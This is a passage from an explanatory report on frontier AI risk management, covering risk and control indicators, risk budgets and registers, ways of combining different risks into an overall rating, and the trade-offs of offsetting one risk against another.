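Staff cannot check each day whether the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. Campos and colleagues therefore translate a risk tolerance into two things staff can measure. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, shows how dangerous a model might be. A key control indicator, such as how many times a month users get around the model's safeguards, shows how well those safeguards work.

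In a fictional example, a rule requires a model that scores 60% on the hacking test Cybench to have level 3 security, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Any two of the score, security level and risk determine the third. If the model's score rises, the company must strengthen its security or accept more risk. If it cannot reach the required level of security, it must stop development until it can.

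Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that wants better coding models might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks. This resembles an allocated risk budget, but the shares go to capabilities, and several models may have the same capability.

The proposed risk register records the risk level of only "the riskiest model" for each danger. If ten models each had a 0.5% yearly chance of enabling a major cyberattack, the register would show 0.5%, while the combined chance could be as high as 5%. To enforce an organization-wide ceiling, the company would have to record all ten and estimate how much their risks overlap.

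### Combining different kinds of risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that methods for judging overall risk remain underdeveloped. Companies usually decide whether each risk is acceptable without stating a rule for the total. It is unclear, for example, whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable. This problem arises even within a single system, before a company tries to add up the risks of several.

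A 2025 comparison covered 12 frameworks for assessing AI from governments, standards bodies and other institutions around the world. Most encourage assessors to put numbers on individual risks, but far fewer explain how to combine them. The numerical rules for doing so take the highest score, average the scores, or add some and subtract others. None of these rules weights risks according to how the system is used, although an unexplained answer matters more in a medical tool than in a game. The frameworks that consider use leave the weighting to the assessor, so two assessors could reach different totals.

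The comparison recommends developing standard weights for particular uses, such as medical imaging, alongside general tests for technical faults. This would make two medical tools easier to compare, but a company that sells both medical tools and games would still need a way to combine the risks of both.

An average safety score can hide a serious problem. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets users compare a model's average score with its worst-case score. If a model scores 90, 90 and 30 on one safety question under different conditions, its average is 70 and its worst case is 30. Users can also choose how much a model's general ability lowers its score. A model with a safety score of 90 and an ability score of 65 gets 90 if ability has no weight and 56 if the two have equal weight.

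Using the highest risk as the overall rating avoids this dilution but ignores the number of risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives a group of scenarios the risk level of its worst member, so 20 scenarios at level 5 count the same as one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for classifying a company's own AI agents, gives a group of connected agents the tier of its riskiest member. This rightly treats a low-risk agent as high-risk if it works with a high-risk one, but two low-risk agents stay in the low tier even if connecting them creates a new danger. The highest rating can help a company decide which systems need attention first, but it cannot show whether total risk exceeds a ceiling.

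### Offsetting one risk against another

Ziosi and colleagues also discuss the established principle of "globally at least equivalent", under which an organization may accept an added risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. An organization-wide ceiling allows such trades automatically because it limits only total risk. These trades can save a lot of money. If removing $1 million of expected harm costs $5 million in one product and $100,000 in another, the organization can protect more people by starting with the second product.

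The objection to offsetting a higher risk in one project with a lower risk in another is that different people may bear the two risks. Suppose a company loosens a chatbot's fraud filter, which costs its elderly users an extra $1 million a year, and fixes a coding agent, which saves its business customers the same amount. Total losses are unchanged, but the elderly users are worse off. The objection is weaker if the same people bear both risks, or if those who face more risk agree to it and are compensated. Otherwise, the company needs a limit on the risk to each group as well as a ceiling on the total. British nuclear inspectors similarly have targets both for the risk to an individual and for accidents that kill many people.

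Offsetting an increase in risk with a reduction elsewhere can leave the expected harm unchanged but make the worst case far more severe. Offsetting is also easy to abuse when estimates are uncertain. If the true reduction could be several times smaller than the estimate, a company can choose a favorable figure and report an equal exchange while its total risk rises.
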